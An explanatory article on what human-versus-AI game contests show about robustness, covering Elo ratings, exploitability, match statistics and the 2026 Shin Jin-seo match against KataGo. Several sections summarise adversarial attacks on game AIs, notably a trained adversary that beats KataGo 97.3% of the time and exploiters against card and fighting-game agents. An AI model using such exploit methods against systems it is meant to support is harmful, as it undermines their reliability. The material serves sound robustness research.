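# Human-versus-AI contests as evidence of robustness

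## Background: playing strength and exploitability

A human-versus-AI contest is a public match or open event in which people compete against an AI system under stated rules. The first famous examples were in chess and Go, and organisers have since held contests in poker, video games, drone racing and air combat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes games as a setting where AI systems have long surpassed the best humans. A champion plays to win, whereas someone trying to break the system may play in ways that no champion would bother with. A win over the best players, which people often treat as proof that a system is reliable, therefore leaves open whether it can withstand someone trying to make it fail.

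Average-case strength is how well a system does against the opponents it usually meets. Robustness, or worst-case performance, is how well it does against the opponent or conditions that are worst for it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ask whether gains in average-case strength also improve robustness. If so, developers can make systems robust simply by making them stronger, but otherwise developers need to work on robustness separately.

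Public results mostly measure average-case strength. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent on the public ranking ladder of an online strategy game for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings, won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They call it superhuman based on these results and on ratings they recomputed from every ranked game of the period. This is a lot of evidence about how the agent performs against the people who play on that ladder, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

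The contests that come up most often in arguments about robustness are these:

| Year | Setting | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beats world champion Garry Kasparov |
| 2016 | Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 2017 | Two-player poker | Libratus beats leading professionals |
| 2019 | Dota 2, a team video game | OpenAI Five beats the reigning world champions, then plays the public online |
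| 2019 | StarCraft II, a strategy video game | DeepMind's AlphaStar reaches the top league of the public ladder |
| 2020 | Simulated dogfights | Heron Systems' program beats an F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials |
| 2022 | Drone racing | The University of Zurich's Swift races three human champions |
| 2023 | Dogfights in real aircraft | An X-62A, a modified F-16 under AI control, flies against a crewed F-16 |
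| 2026 | Generals.io, an online strategy game | The agent of Straka and colleagues tops the public ladder |

### How the programs learn and choose moves

Several of these systems learned largely by self-play, or playing copies of themselves. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure as a loop in which a new version of the player trains until it beats the current version, then replaces it. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the learner can keep learning from the games. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues draw on, David Silver of the AlphaGo team described the process as millions of "micro discoveries" built on one another.

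DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard model for board games. One design, trained separately for each game, learned Go, chess and shogi from self-play and beat the strongest existing program in each, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. KataGo, an open-source Go program that matters a great deal for the study of robustness, follows the same recipe. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. (Some earlier programs used two separate networks for these jobs, hence the older terms "policy network" and "value network".)

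The network usually picks a move with the help of a tree search, which explores possible continuations. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, describes this search. Each pass starts at the current position and follows a sequence of moves and replies. At every step it favours moves with good predicted results so far and moves that the policy head rates as likely, with extra weight on those that earlier passes have explored less. The pass ends at a new position, which the network evaluates, and the estimate updates the averages for all the positions leading to it. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value head learns to predict who won. A better network therefore improves the search, which gives the network better results to imitate.

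A program's visit count is the number of positions its search examines before a move. More visits mean stronger play, so researchers adjust the count to set the program's strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network in their study plays at about the level of a top-100 European player with no search, and far above any human with 4,096 visits per move. Visit counts are only useful for comparing settings of the same program. For example, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a chess match while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

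### Elo ratings and transitivity

Elo ratings, which began in chess, turn a record of wins and losses into one number per player. The difference between two numbers predicts the result. On the usual chess scale, a player rated a beats a player rated b with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

The system predicts that a player rated 200 points above an opponent will win about 76% of the time. After each game, it adds K × (result − prediction) to the player's rating and subtracts the same amount from the opponent's. The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that scales the change. Ratings therefore change much more after a surprising win than after an expected one.

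A single rating per player can only work if skill is roughly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the textbook case where this fails. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that when matchups don't fit Elo's model, the long-run ratings depend on who plays whom. Their proof uses a schedule in which some pairs never meet, and three players are enough to show the effect. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 75% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, all three end up with the same rating. If A and C never meet, A's rating settles about 191 points above B's, and B's about 191 above C's. Those ratings imply that A would beat C about 90% of the time, although A would actually win only 25% of their games.

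Elo can give odd results even when every agent has played every other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) includes a case in which one agent beats both of its rivals more often than not, another beats only one, and Elo gives the two the same rating. Missing pairings are a more serious problem for judging a contest, because a system's rating is based on the opponents it faced, and a specialist who would beat it may never have played it.

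### Exploitability

Game theory offers a measure that does not depend on which opponents a player happened to face. It applies most cleanly to two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy, or policy, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player might face. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing, as Heinrich and Silver (2016) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. The value is the result when both sides play perfectly.

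Exploitability is the distance by which a fixed strategy falls short of that guarantee. In the definition of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, with slightly simpler letters, it is

δ(π) = V − u(π, b(π)).

Here π is the system's strategy, and u(π, π′) is the system's average payoff when its opponent plays π′. The best response to π, written b(π), is the opponent strategy that makes this payoff as small as possible. V is the value of the game, the highest average payoff that any strategy can guarantee. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can push the system's average payoff below V, and a larger δ means that a best response pushes it further below V. Where one seat has an advantage, as with the first move in chess, researchers average over both seats. V then cancels out, so they don't need to know it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods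 for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) uses this averaged form, in which zero exploitability means that no opponent can do better than tie in the long run.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much exploitability can differ from results. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its opponents as a group play 60% scissors, 20% rock and 20% paper. Against them, rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game, paper earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and scissors breaks even. The player's average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.1 per game, so over a thousand games it should finish about 100 points ahead.

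Now let one opponent play nothing but paper. The player's rock loses every time, its paper draws and its scissors wins, for an average of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. No opponent can do better than that, since always playing rock only breaks even against this player and always playing scissors loses. The value of the game is 0 because the two sides are in identical positions, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Two other strategies help to put that figure in context:

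| Strategy | Average against the field | Average against its best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.40 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | +0.10 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order by results is the exact reverse of the order by exploitability. Playing more games against the same field would only make the figures in the first column more precise.

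In a game this small, anyone can find the best response by trying all three options. Nobody can do this for Go, because an exact calculation has to go through the whole tree of possible games, which Timbers and colleagues put at roughly 10^170 decision points. They instead hold the system fixed and train a new player against it. The fixed system then becomes part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) can look for a good reply. Whatever the trained opponent wins is a lower bound on the system's exploitability. If the opponent fails to win, the result is harder to interpret, since the training may just have missed a good reply.

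Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but nobody would call them equally good. The researchers suggest also considering how hard the weakness is to find, for instance how much training an attacker needs.

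### Reasons to expect strong self-play systems to be robust

It was reasonable to hope that stronger systems would also be more robust. Self-play constantly exposes a system to attack, since each new version must beat the last to replace it. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play will tend to have already found the easy exploits and trained the system out of them.

A theorem also supports this hope. In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play, a procedure in which each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play itself provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go,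 where both players see everything.

The averaging in fictitious play is essential. If plain self-play in rock-paper-scissors starts from "always rock", the best reply is "always paper", the best reply to that is "always scissors", and the best reply to that is "always rock" again. Every version beats the one before it in every game, but the newest version is always as exploitable as a player can be. The average over all the versions approaches playing each move one third of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that plain self-play implicitly assumes transitivity, meaning that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones.

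The convergence results also assume conditions that real training does not meet. The replies must be best responses, or close to it, over the whole game, and the process must run long enough to converge. A Go program trains for a limited time with a network of limited size, and sees only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Perfect play is infeasible in a game that large, so the program must have weaknesses. The theorem does not establish how serious they are or how easily someone could find them.

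Results are less reassuring in games of imperfect information, where players hide information from each other or move at the same time. Heinrich and Silver found that common reinforcement learning methods diverged in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, while their own method, which does keep an average, approached equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on the fighting game Street Fighter in which a newly trained exploiter learned to beat the policies from every training method compared, including methods designed to be hard to exploit. People also beat these policies fairly consistently, using a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

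Rudolph and colleagues give some reason to think that self-play can produce players that are hard to exploit. In 7,000 training runs on five games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, methods built on game-theoretic guarantees failed to outperform simpler, well-tuned ones in self-play. They add that in complex games, even a player with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably in practice. But their games were variants of liar's dice, tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex, and nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for full-size Go.

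A separate argument comes from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and width represents how much strategies at that level beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The shape is wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrows towards the best play, where skill decides nearly everything. If so, a superhuman program sits near the upper tip, and few strategies should be able to beat it without being better all round.

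Czarnecki and colleagues' proof covers the wide part. It shows that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, using very weak players who spend their early moves signalling who they are and then win or lose by prior arrangement. The evidence for the narrowing is empirical and comes from samples. For most games, these were about 1,000 search programs of varying depth, and for Go they played only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The StarCraft data came from 900 AlphaStar agents, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that these reflect how AlphaStar trained more than StarCraft as a whole. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess with more than 10,000 games from an online platform, has since added some support from human play, finding the strongest cycling at middling ratings.

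We can infer robustness from this picture only if we assume that the samples include the sort of opponent an attacker would build. But nobody designed the small-board search programs, or picked the Chinese chess players, to beat one particular strong opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, just as rock would look useless to someone who had only seen it play paper.

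The ordering is also looser than the picture suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into groups and prove that a higher group, playing its best mixture, at least breaks even on average against a lower one. They state that this does not hold for each individual strategy. A weak strategy may therefore beat a particular strong one, and a program with fixed weights gives an attacker a single strategy to target. This happened in full-size Go, where an adversary that loses to human amateurs beats KataGo.

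## What a match score can and cannot show

A match is a small sample of a program's play. If a program beats a champion 4–1, its true chance of winning each game might be 80%, but a chance of 60% or 95% could also easily produce that score. A confidence interval gives the range of win probabilities that fit the score reasonably well.

### From a score to a win probability

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, suits short matches because it works directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of wins in a fixed number of games. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends exact or Bayesian methods for small samples over the usual approximations. For s wins in n games, the lower end of the 95% interval is the win probability p at which a program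 would win s or more games only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.025, summing over k from s to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k wins among n games. The upper end is the p at which the program would win s games or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the program wins every game, the upper end is 100%.

For a 5–0 score, the sum has one term, p^5 = 0.025, so p = 0.478. A program that wins slightly less than half its games against an opponent would sweep a five-game match one time in forty. For 4–1, the lower end solves 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5 = 0.025, which gives 0.284, and the upper end solves 1 − p^5 = 0.025, which gives 0.995.

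| Score | Where it comes from | 95% interval for the win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 28.4% to 99.5% |
| 5–0 | Heron Systems' program against an F-16 pilot | 47.8% to 100% |
| 20–0 | ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program, against four professionals | 83.2% to 100% |
| 60–0 | A later AlphaGo in online games | 94.0% to 100% |

The "95%" describes the method. If people repeated the same experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, and often more, because the method is cautious. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every win probability as equally likely gives a range of 54% to 99.6% for a 5–0 score, which is still very wide.

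A small advantage takes far more games to detect than a large one. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) tested a new agent against ByteRL, the 2022 champion program in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Rubin fixed the number of games at 10,000 in advance, and the new agent won 51.35% of them, with a confidence interval of 50.37% to 52.33%. After 1,000 games, the margin would have been about three points either way, too wide to show which program was stronger.

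### The assumptions behind the interval

The calculation assumes that the games are independent, that the system stays the same, and that future opponents resemble past ones. All three assumptions are doubtful in a short match against one person.

Games in a match affect each other. A player who has lost twice may tire, take more risks or find a better plan. A program that always answers the same moves in the same way may win the same game twice if its opponent repeats an opening. Sixty wins in identical games would provide no more information than one win, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the win rate.

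Developers may also update the system between games, or release a version that runs on weaker hardware than the one that played. Such changes can greatly affect how well it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network in their study is about 1,760 Elo points stronger with 512 visits per move than with no search, so a score at one setting is little evidence of how well the system plays at the other.

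The assumption about opponents matters most for robustness. Lu advises testers with limited resources to spread their trials over many possible scenarios, but a match against one champion covers a single scenario many times. ELF OpenGo's twenty wins came against only four people, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. More games against the same four would not show how the program performs against players with a different style. An attacker is an even more extreme case, because an attacker has a way to beat this particular system and so is not a random draw from the pool of past opponents.

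### Why thousands of wins leave the worst case open

Suppose that one in a thousand possible opponents knows an exploit that beats a program 97% of the time, and that the program wins every game against everyone else. Its overall win rate is

0.999 × 100% + 0.001 × 3% = 99.903%.

The exploit lowers the average by about 0.1 percentage points, but the program wins only 3% of its games against the opponents who know the exploit.

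A tester who draws opponents at random may never meet one of them. The chance of missing them all is 0.999^n after n opponents:

| Opponents drawn at random | Chance that none knows the exploit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% |
| 60 | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% |

Even when an opponent exploits a weakness in the program, the game is recorded as one more loss in a long record. If the program normally wins 90% of its games, a tester would need about 350,000 games to measure its win rate to within 0.1 percentage points. The tester would have to look at how the program lost, since anything unusual would not be visible in the total.

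More sophisticated statistics can estimate rare failures, but the estimates still depend on where the sample comes from. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a language model is to produce a harmful answer to each query in a sample, then uses those estimates to forecast the worst case among n new queries. If F is the share of queries whose risk is below some threshold, the chance that at least one of the n exceeds it is 1 − F^n. This is the same calculation as in the table, and it assumes that the new queries come from the same distribution as the sample. An attacker can choose a query or a style of play that was rare or absent in the sample.

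Random testing can also be impractical when failures are rare, even when nobody is trying to cause them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that showing a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. They tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid's entire training. When they used random testing to compare 50 versions, 36 never failed, so the test gave no way to choose between those 36.

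Searching for failures worked much better. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting positions would make the humanoid fall, using data from earlier versions that fell more often. They then tested the positions with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, they found a fall within about 33 episodes, some 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. The search only used starting positions that could occur in normal operation. A game opponent has more freedom because they can choose moves throughout and steer the game towards positions that normal play rarely reaches.

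KataGo had weaknesses that a very large amount of play failed to expose. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 56.6 million games against itself, and professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Their adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting where it plays far above human strength.

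Rubin's card-game results show that two programs can look equal in a match but differ widely under attack. A version of the new agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an attacker against each of them separately. The attacker's win rate settled at about 90% against ByteRL but only 62% against the new agent. Part of this gap may come from the test conditions, because the new agent knew its opponent's deck in the attack runs but not in the head-to-head games.

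### Converting a win rate into an Elo gap

Reports of strength often give an Elo rating instead of a win rate. Running the Elo formula backwards turns a win rate w into a rating gap:

gap = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w)).

A 90% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 382 points, and 97% to 604. The gap grows without limit as the win rate approaches 100%, so a perfect score cannot determine a rating. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, call the gap "necessarily indeterminate" in that case and give 800 as a notional figure. FIDE's conversion table gives 538 points for a 97% score, while the formula above gives 604. The two agree closely at 80%, but for lopsided results the rating depends heavily on the choice of curve.

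An Elo estimate based on the score of a short match is still uncertain. A 4–1 win gives an estimated lead of 241 points, but the 95% interval runs from 161 points below the opponent to 918 above. The lower end of the interval is 15 points below the opponent for a 5–0 win and 479 points above for a 60–0 win.

Researchers also compare players who have never met by adding up rating gaps along a chain of opponents, so any error in the first gap carries through to the final estimate. Wang and colleagues placed KataGo on a human rating scale by starting from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record. They assumed that ELF was at least 400 points above the best human, then added and subtracted gaps measured between programs. They acknowledge that 20–0 supports only a win rate of about 83%, or 277 points. Starting from that figure would lower every later estimate by about 120 points. Separately, they compared KataGo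 without search against human ranks on a Go server and got a broadly similar answer.

Chaining can fail even when the order of strength is clear. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. From the first two results, Elo would predict that A beats C only 57% of the time.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact condition under which Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities. For every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, of B beating C and of C beating A must sum to zero. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of win probability to loss probability. Under Elo, they are proportional to the difference between the two players' ratings, and for three players with ratings a, b and c these differences cancel: (a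 − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

Real programs break this condition. In results that Balduzzi and Tuyls's team analysed, an AlphaGo variant using only its value network beat a variant using only its policy network 70% of the time. The policy variant beat Zen, another Go program, every time, and Zen beat the value variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that researchers have also observed such cycles in StarCraft II and Dota 2.

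The adversary that beats KataGo is a far more extreme case. It wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which implies a rating about 620 points higher. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's rating exceeds 4,500 even at 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. The adversary's rating should therefore be above 5,100. But a novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. No single rating can account for both its wins over KataGo and its losses to beginners.

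A richer rating system can represent cycles. Balduzzi, Tuyls and their co-authors give each player extra numbers that describe how it interacts with others, and use them to correctly predict the favourite in all three AlphaGo and Zen matchups. However, the extra numbers must come from results. Hamilton and colleagues explain that measuring cycles requires estimates of the win probability between every pair of players, and they doubt that any method can avoid needing a large dataset.

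### What wins establish, and what a repeatable loss adds

A good score is still evidence of strength. A program with only a 30% chance of winning each game would sweep a five-game match about once in 400 attempts, so a 5–0 result makes it unlikely that the opponent was much the better player on the day. A 60–0 record is strong evidence that the program would usually beat similar players under the same rules if they play normally. This is enough for many purposes. People mostly use KataGo to practise and to analyse games, and neither use involves someone trying to trick it. A record of 1,000 independent wins without a loss would also put the program's failure rate in ordinary play below about 0.4%, at the same confidence level as before.

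A match against one opponent can set an upper limit on a system's worst-case win rate but not a lower one, however many games the system wins. If the system loses five games in a row, the 95% interval puts its win rate against that opponent, and therefore its worst-case win rate, below about 52%. Sixty straight losses put it below 6%.

The assumptions that fail in a public match are easier to satisfy when testing an exploit. If the attacker and the system are both fixed programs, researchers can run as many new games between them as they like. The adversary's 973 wins in 1,000 games give an interval of about 96% to 98% for its win rate in future games between the same two programs at the same settings.

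A single loss does not show that a program has an exploitable weakness, and neither does a short winning streak picked out of a large record. If a thousand players, each exactly as good as the program, played it five times each, about 31 of them would win all five games by luck. A claimed exploit therefore needs to be tested in new games, played after someone has identified the method. It also needs a comparison with other opponents, because a player who beats the program may just be better at the game. For this reason, Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beats the program but loses to players whom the program beats.

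## Reading the conditions of a match: chess and Go, 1997 to 2026

A score belongs to the conditions that produced it. With different hardware, a different clock or a different starting position, the same two players might have finished with another result. The conditions also determine what kind of opponent the program faced. That opponent may have practised against it for years or never seen it play, and may have felt free to try anything or obliged to play in the usual way. These are worth checking before treating a result as evidence about a system:

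| Condition | What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap | Did the two sides start level? | With a head start, a win no longer shows who is stronger |
| Time and computing power | How long did each side have, and on what hardware? | The program's strength depends on how many positions it can examine |
| Changes between games | Did the developers adjust the program during the match? | A weakness from one game may be gone by the next |
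| Preparation | What could each side study beforehand? | A player who has never practised against a program has little chance of finding its weaknesses |
| Resignation | When could a player give up? | An early resignation can turn a position that was still open into a loss |
| Prizes | What did the money reward? | A player who earns money by winning may not look for the same things as one who earns it by finding failures |
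| Odd but legal tactics | Would people accept a win that came from a trick? | An unwritten rule can keep out the tactics that matter most for robustness |

Handicaps and computing power mainly affect how strong the program looks. Preparation, prizes and attitudes to unusual tactics matter more for robustness, because they determine whether anyone was able to look for a weakness and had a reason to.

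### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997, Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue 3½–2½. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. The two sides started level but had very unequal access to each other's play. IBM's team, which included several grandmasters, could study hundreds of Kasparov's games. Kasparov asked to see recent games by the new machine, but IBM did not provide them.

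The rules also allowed IBM to change the program between games. Miguel Illescas, one of the team's grandmasters, said years later that they had added a knight sacrifice to Deep Blue's stored openings on the morning of the final game. Kasparov happened to choose that opening the same day and lost in 19 moves. He was playing against both a machine and the experts who kept adjusting it, a combination that is harder to exploit than a fixed program.

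Kasparov did try odd but legal tactics. He opened game 3 by moving his queen's pawn one square, a passive move that top players rarely choose, to take Deep Blue out of its prepared openings. Chess players regarded this "anti-computer" style as a normal way to play a machine, but without practice games Kasparov had to guess where Deep Blue's weaknesses were. The game ended in a draw. He had resigned game 2 in a position where analysts soon found a likely draw, so the match score includes a win that Deep Blue had not yet secured. After the match, IBM retired the machine and declined a rematch, so nobody could test whether the result would repeat.

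Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, met DeepMind's AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. They played without a handicap, and each side had two hours per game plus overtime. DeepMind had not trained AlphaGo specifically to play Lee. Lee had little to study beyond the five published games that AlphaGo had won against the European champion, Fan Hui, five months earlier, and the program had improved a great deal since then. Lee lost the first three games.

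At move 78 of game 4, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, so its search was unlikely to examine the move closely. Commentators later found that AlphaGo could have refuted the move, but it answered badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that the program's estimate of its winning chances was still about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of poor moves and resigned.

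This is the most informative game of the match for studying robustness. AlphaGo reached a position in which it misjudged its prospects for several moves in a row, and it played much worse once it was behind. Hassabis also treated the loss as informative, telling reporters that it would help his team identify weaknesses to fix (Fortune, 2016). It is unclear whether Lee had found an exploit, because he won one game, lost the next, and never had the chance to try the same idea repeatedly against the same version.

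In May 2017, a stronger AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0. Ke had more to study than Lee, including AlphaGo's 60 online wins. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this was poor evidence of a close game because AlphaGo was designed only to maximise its chance of winning and would give up points to make a win safer. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, told the game designer Frank Lantz in 2026 that Ke could not have won any of the three games. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match and never released it, so outside researchers could not attack it.

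### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Ten years after Lee's match, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. This time the reports detail most of the conditions, which differ from those of 2016 in almost every respect.

In Go, the players surround territory on a 19×19 grid, and whoever has more points at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives about seven points of compensation, called komi. Shin, as Black, had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Morse values this head start at about 18 points.

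Shin chose this handicap himself. Before the match, he described a win on even terms as impossible, and he thought three stones would favour him and two would give him a reasonable fight (quoted by the Korean reporter 이 in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, 2026). He had never won a training game against AI with only two stones, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026).

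The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by overtime at 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Game 2 lasted 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). KataGo's roughly 145 moves could have taken at most 48 minutes, leaving about four hours for Shin. The handicap and the extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026), a course on a Go teaching site.

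KataGo also had to stop calculating whenever it was Shin's turn. Programs often use an opponent's thinking time to search ahead, which Go programmers call pondering. If Shin thought for five minutes, pondering would have given KataGo five more minutes of search, 15 times its usual 20 seconds, although it would have spent some of that time on replies Shin didn't play.

The program ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. This is a respectable setup, but much more powerful ones are possible, and Morse mentions that people running KataGo at home with longer searches sometimes got different moves. The visit count also depends on the size of the network as well as the hardware and time limit, because a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. KataGo therefore may not have played at any of the strengths that researchers have measured at a fixed number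 of visits.

Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group of stones. A rule like this prevents a discouraged player from conceding too early, as Kasparov seems to have done in 1997. Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million per win, with a car worth about 100 million won as a bonus for at least two wins. All three games went ahead whatever the score.

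| Game | Date | Result | How it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | Shin attacked in the centre, failed, and lost a large group |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | Shin filled a corner early, then survived a difficult fight |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | Shin took territory and mostly avoided fighting |

This was better than most people in the Go world had expected. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on South Korea's Yonhap agency, says many would have counted a single win as a success. With only three games, though, the 95% interval for Shin's chance of winning a game runs from about 9% to 99%.

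At the start of game 3, KataGo put Shin's chance of winning at 99%. KataGo's value head is trained on self-play, so it predicts what would happen if both sides played like KataGo. A professional can still be likely to lose from a position that KataGo would almost certainly win against a copy of itself. Morse says that FineArt, another top Go program, wins about 90% of its online games against professionals who start with two stones, although those are casual games played at a minute a move.

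#### Was handicap mode on?

It is unclear whether KataGo played in its handicap mode or its normal mode. Its developers trained the handicap mode on games between copies with unequal visit counts. In this mode, it tends to play aggressive, complicated moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. In its normal mode, it chooses moves as though the opponent will reply about as well as KataGo itself would. Against such an opponent, most moves from 18 points behind lead to gradual defeat, so KataGo has less reason to complicate the game.

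Normal KataGo is still better at playing from behind than many programs. *Updates and a New Run*, a post about the project on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, attributes this to KataGo's secondary aim of maximising its score. A program that considers only its chance of winning has little basis for choosing between moves once they all appear to lose, whereas KataGo can still look for the move that loses by the least.

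Morse told Lantz that some of the handicap features had been "tuned down" for the match. He thinks KataGo would have made game 2 harder for Shin with those features, and might have won it. Morse had talked with David Wu, KataGo's creator, during the match but did not help organise it. KataGo's second move in game 1 is difficult to explain on his account, because it was so unusual that he at first took it as a sign that handicap mode was on. KataGo's search has a small random element, so the move was possible in normal mode, but Morse considers that extremely unlikely.

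If handicap mode was off, Shin beat KataGo without the setting designed for this kind of game, and the result may not extend to KataGo with it on. Morse has heard that the sponsors hope to hold the match every year and may turn on both handicap mode and pondering next time, which would better show how much the two settings help.

### How Shin used what he knew about KataGo

Shin could prepare far more thoroughly than Kasparov or Lee. KataGo is free to download, and Korean professionals use it for training more than any other program. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin spends over ten hours a day studying with AI and that 37.5% of his moves match the AI's recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5%. KataGo had no information about Shin, or even about whether its opponent was human.

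Shin's preparation failed at first. He said that KataGo's strange second move in game 1 brought everything he had prepared to nothing, and that he even felt like asking to restart the game. According to Morse, Shin thought KataGo was trying to trick him rather than play the best moves, and he became too defensive. He then had to take risks to make up for it. A small mistake at move 90 meant he had to kill a group of white stones in the centre, and AI is exceptionally good at saving groups in trouble.

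For game 2, Shin chose a plan that left KataGo less room to catch up. He played the "flying knife", a very long joseki (a standard sequence of corner moves that players have worked out in advance). 羊城晚报's report on the game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), explains that he wanted to fill as much of the board as possible while he was still ahead. The sequence is full of traps for someone working it out during a game, but Shin had learned the correct answers from KataGo and memorised them. KataGo cannot represent the possibility that an opponent knows a difficult sequence by heart, so it could not take this into account when it allowed the sequence.

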